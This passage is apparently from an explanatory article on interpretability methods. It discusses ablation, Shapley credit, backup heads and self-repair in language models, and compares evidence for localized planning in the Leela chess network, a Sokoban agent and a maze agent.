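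| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either of two components is enough on its own, disabling one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both are needed, disabling either one destroys performance completely. Each then appears responsible for all of the performance, and the two effects add up to twice the original performance.

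The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group, avoids this kind of double counting. To calculate it, we switch the components on one at a time, record how much each adds, and average over all possible orders:

φ(A) = average of [v(S and A) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of components already on. If either component is enough, A adds 1 when it is turned on first and 0 when it is turned on second. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it is turned on first and 1 when it is turned on second. A and B each average one half in both cases, so their values always add up to the total of 1.

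But the Shapley value divides credit among components without showing where a computation happens. A component with a value of one half could be able to do all the planning but have a duplicate, or it could be a relay without which the component that plans has no effect. To distinguish the two cases, we have to subtract the damage from disabling each component separately from the damage from disabling both. If either component alone is enough to plan, the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If they contribute independently, it is 0.

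*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to that of two components that can replace each other, found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help write the correct name, Mary. The model's score for Mary is normally 2.57 higher than its score for John, and disabling all three heads changes the gap by only 0.28. Other researchers had already identified eight backup heads. Disabling all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

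Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network may fail to distinguish an idle backup from a component that does nothing. Their method first disables the known components, then looks for others whose effect grows. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation. When they instead started by disabling other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on starting with the right components.

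Testing every combination of parts is impossible in a large network. Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs and 2³⁶⁰ possible sets. Starting from a known head such as L12H12 reduces the work to two extra runs per position for each remaining head. There is already some evidence that Leela's heads share work. In the forgotten puzzles, cutting the connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 displaced the correct move more often than cutting it in L12H12 alone. In puzzles where no single head matters much, several heads may be able to replace each other.

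### Self-repair

When researchers disable one part of a network, later parts sometimes seem to compensate, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other statements.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the answer, with everything else held constant. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is disabled and the rest of the network can adjust. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although we might expect it to be larger because disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. After a layer was disabled, a later attention layer often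 contributed more than usual, and late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues warn against assuming that a component is unimportant just because removing it has little effect. They suggest that networks may be more likely to compensate for the loss of their more important components.

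Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of language models when they disabled single heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from word to word. They doubted that one mechanism could explain it, and estimated that the rescaling described above might account for about 30% of it.

Ahmad and colleagues now argue that much of the compensation is already present before anyone disables anything. In their account, some later units always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, and this opposition fades when the signal does. For a unit r, they write its contribution to the correct answer as

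E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose applied to the main signal, γ is how strongly the unit responds to it, and "own" is what the unit contributes independently of it. A negative γ means that the unit works against the signal. Of 81 units that the main signal could reach in four language models, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. One unit in the model Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin for the correct answer by 2.1 in the intact model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal, the unit's contribution passed zero and reached +3.9. After fitting the formula at three doses, they could predict the response at doses in between fairly well. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so the formula no longer holds.

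To locate planning, it matters whether a backup takes over when a component is disabled or a later part was already cancelling some of the component's effect. Suppose a component adds 10 to a move's score and a later part always subtracts 70% of whatever the component adds, for a net gain of 3. Disabling the component lowers the score by only 3. This looks like 70% self-repair, but no backup has taken over, and the ablation correctly measures the component's net contribution. If a backup does take over, the ablation hides the fact that the component was doing the job. Disabling the later part in an intact network should help to tell the two cases apart, because the score rises if that part was subtracting and stays the same if it was an idle backup.

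Researchers have not settled which account fits better. Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the same kind of sentence that Gong and colleagues used, and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their formula, all with a negative γ. They also estimated that rescaling accounts for no more than 4.5% of the compensation in their own task, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated.

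Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide more evidence that layers oppose each other in normal operation. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing is disabled. The effect is absent at the start of training and develops gradually. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so these corrections can't fully explain self-repair.

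All of this evidence comes from language models. Leela is also a transformer whose late layers often revise earlier preferences, so similar effects would not be surprising, but researchers have not yet measured how much, if at all, the game networks compensate. Until they do, a small effect from disabling one part of Leela is weak evidence that the part does not matter.

### The game studies side by side

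The table compares the main interventions by Jenner and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues, and Mini and colleagues. The last column gives the strongest conclusion each result supports on its own.

| Part disabled or edited | Share of the network | Effect | Control or comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela: activations on the 3rd move's target square | 1 of 64 squares, in one of 15 layers | Log-odds of the correct move fall by 1.88 on average | Largest effect among 61 other squares: 0.55 | None of these; it shows where information is held on the board |
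| Leela: the L12H12 connection from the 3rd move to the 1st | 1 of about 1.5 million attention weights | Log-odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from the head's other 4,095 weights | A localized relay, in some puzzles |
| Leela: connections out of the 3rd move's target, in heads for that piece | One square's connections in 22 to 29 of 360 heads | Log-odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of longer puzzles | Little effect in heads for other pieces or on a random square | None of these; the heads are spread over all layers |
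| Sokoban: memory in all path channels | 59 of 96 output channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% | 37 other channels: 10.5%; 37 random path channels: 41.3% | A plan in identifiable channels, but not in a small part |
| Sokoban: edits to box-movement channels | 20 of 96 output channels | Agent takes a different chosen action in 86.3% of cases | Edits using a probe: 82.5% | The closest to a localized plan |
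| Sokoban: edits to channels that copy the next action | 4 of 96 output channels | Agent takes a different chosen action in 99.7% of cases | No separate control | A localized relay |
| Maze: activations in the cheese channels, from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | 11 of 128 channels in one layer | Most probable action changes in 40% of mazes | Cheese in the same place: 11% | Part of a goal, localized |
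| Maze: one activation in channel 55 | 1 of 32,768 activations in one layer | Agent often walks to the marked place | Real cheese at the same place works better | Part of a goal, localized |

The shares do not measure how localized a computation is. The single weight in L12H12 is a tiny part of the network, but its effect depends on the information it carries, which comes from earlier layers. Similarly, the effect of the single activation in the maze network depends on later layers, which turn a marked location into a direction.

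The cautious reading is that L12H12 relays information. The experiments show that information at the 3rd move's target square affects the first move through this head, but they don't show that the head evaluates anything. It may still do some of the computation itself, since attention heads transform the information they copy.

Clearing 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) caused 72% of the damage done by clearing them all, which fits a plan spread over the whole group. The damage was too large for the channels to be full duplicates of one another and too small for every channel to be indispensable. The fit is rough, because each level counts as solved or failed and the solve rate need not fall in proportion to the information lost.

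This ablation also shows more about where the agent stores its plan than where it makes it, because clearing a channel's memory removes what the network worked out in earlier steps. The evidence that the same channels help construct the plan comes from the kernels connecting them, which extend routes and cut them back. The network applies these kernels at every square and reuses them at every tick, so planning can be located most precisely in their weights, rather than at a particular square or tick.

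The maze results concern a goal, but even that is only partly localized. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Editing several cheese channels redirected the agent more reliably than editing one, even when the single edit was stronger, which suggests that several channels help direct the agent. Disabling all 11 cheese channels would probably not remove the goal completely, since there are signs of other mechanisms outside them.

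### What stronger evidence adds

A *sufficiency test* reverses an ordinary ablation by keeping X working and disabling everything else. In the example with two components, it distinguishes the cases that the Shapley value cannot. With only A working, the network still succeeds if either component is enough, but fails if both are needed.

The Sokoban study contains a test of this kind, although Taufeeque and colleagues present it as a control. Clearing the memory of the 37 other channels leaves the agent with only the path channels' memory, and the solve rate falls by just 10.5%, so that memory is nearly sufficient for carrying information from one step to the next. The other channels still take part in the computation within each step, so the test doesn't show that the path channels could plan alone. For Leela, setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero shows that one connection is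 nearly enough within that head. The test doesn't cover the other 359 heads, which keep working.

A large enough part of a network always passes a sufficiency test, because the whole network is sufficient for everything it does. The result is therefore useful only if the part is small, and even a small sufficient part might be a backup that is normally idle.

*Predicted edits* address the concern that an intervention only causes damage. But an edit that produces the predicted action is not enough to show planning, because the edited channel may only copy the next action. The edit has to change a later step and produce the right change in an earlier one. In Sokoban, when Bush and colleagues edited the network to represent the agent entering a corridor later, the agent first pushed a box out of the way. A channel that only carried the next action could not produce that result.

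Weight-level explanations show how a component computes its output. They also depend less on the choice of inputs, because the weights are the same for every position, while an ablation describes only the positions that researchers tested. Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation of the Sokoban kernels to correctly predict that stronger kernels would help the agent solve larger levels. In language models, Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict from the weights alone how strongly a unit would respond to an intervention, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Such explanations are rarely complete. The Sokoban agent still has 21 channels that no one has labelled, and there is no comparable account of Leela.

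*Causal scrubbing* is the general method behind the resampling test in the maze network. The researcher lists the features thought to matter to a component, then replaces the component's activations with those from other inputs that share these features. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behaviour should not change. Listing more features than necessary makes the test easier to pass because it allows fewer replacements, so the test is most informative when the list is short.

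The method could help to decide what L12H12 carries in the knight sacrifice. The head might carry the information that a rook can reach h4 safely, or the information that a rook on h4 would win. Researchers could replace the head's input at h4 with the input from a position where the rook can reach the square safely but gains nothing there. If Leela still played the sacrifice as confidently as before, the first hypothesis would be enough, and the head would not need to represent what the future move achieves. If Leela's confidence dropped, but recovered when the input came from a position where the rook wins by a different checkmate from h4, the head would be carrying something closer to the result of looking ahead.
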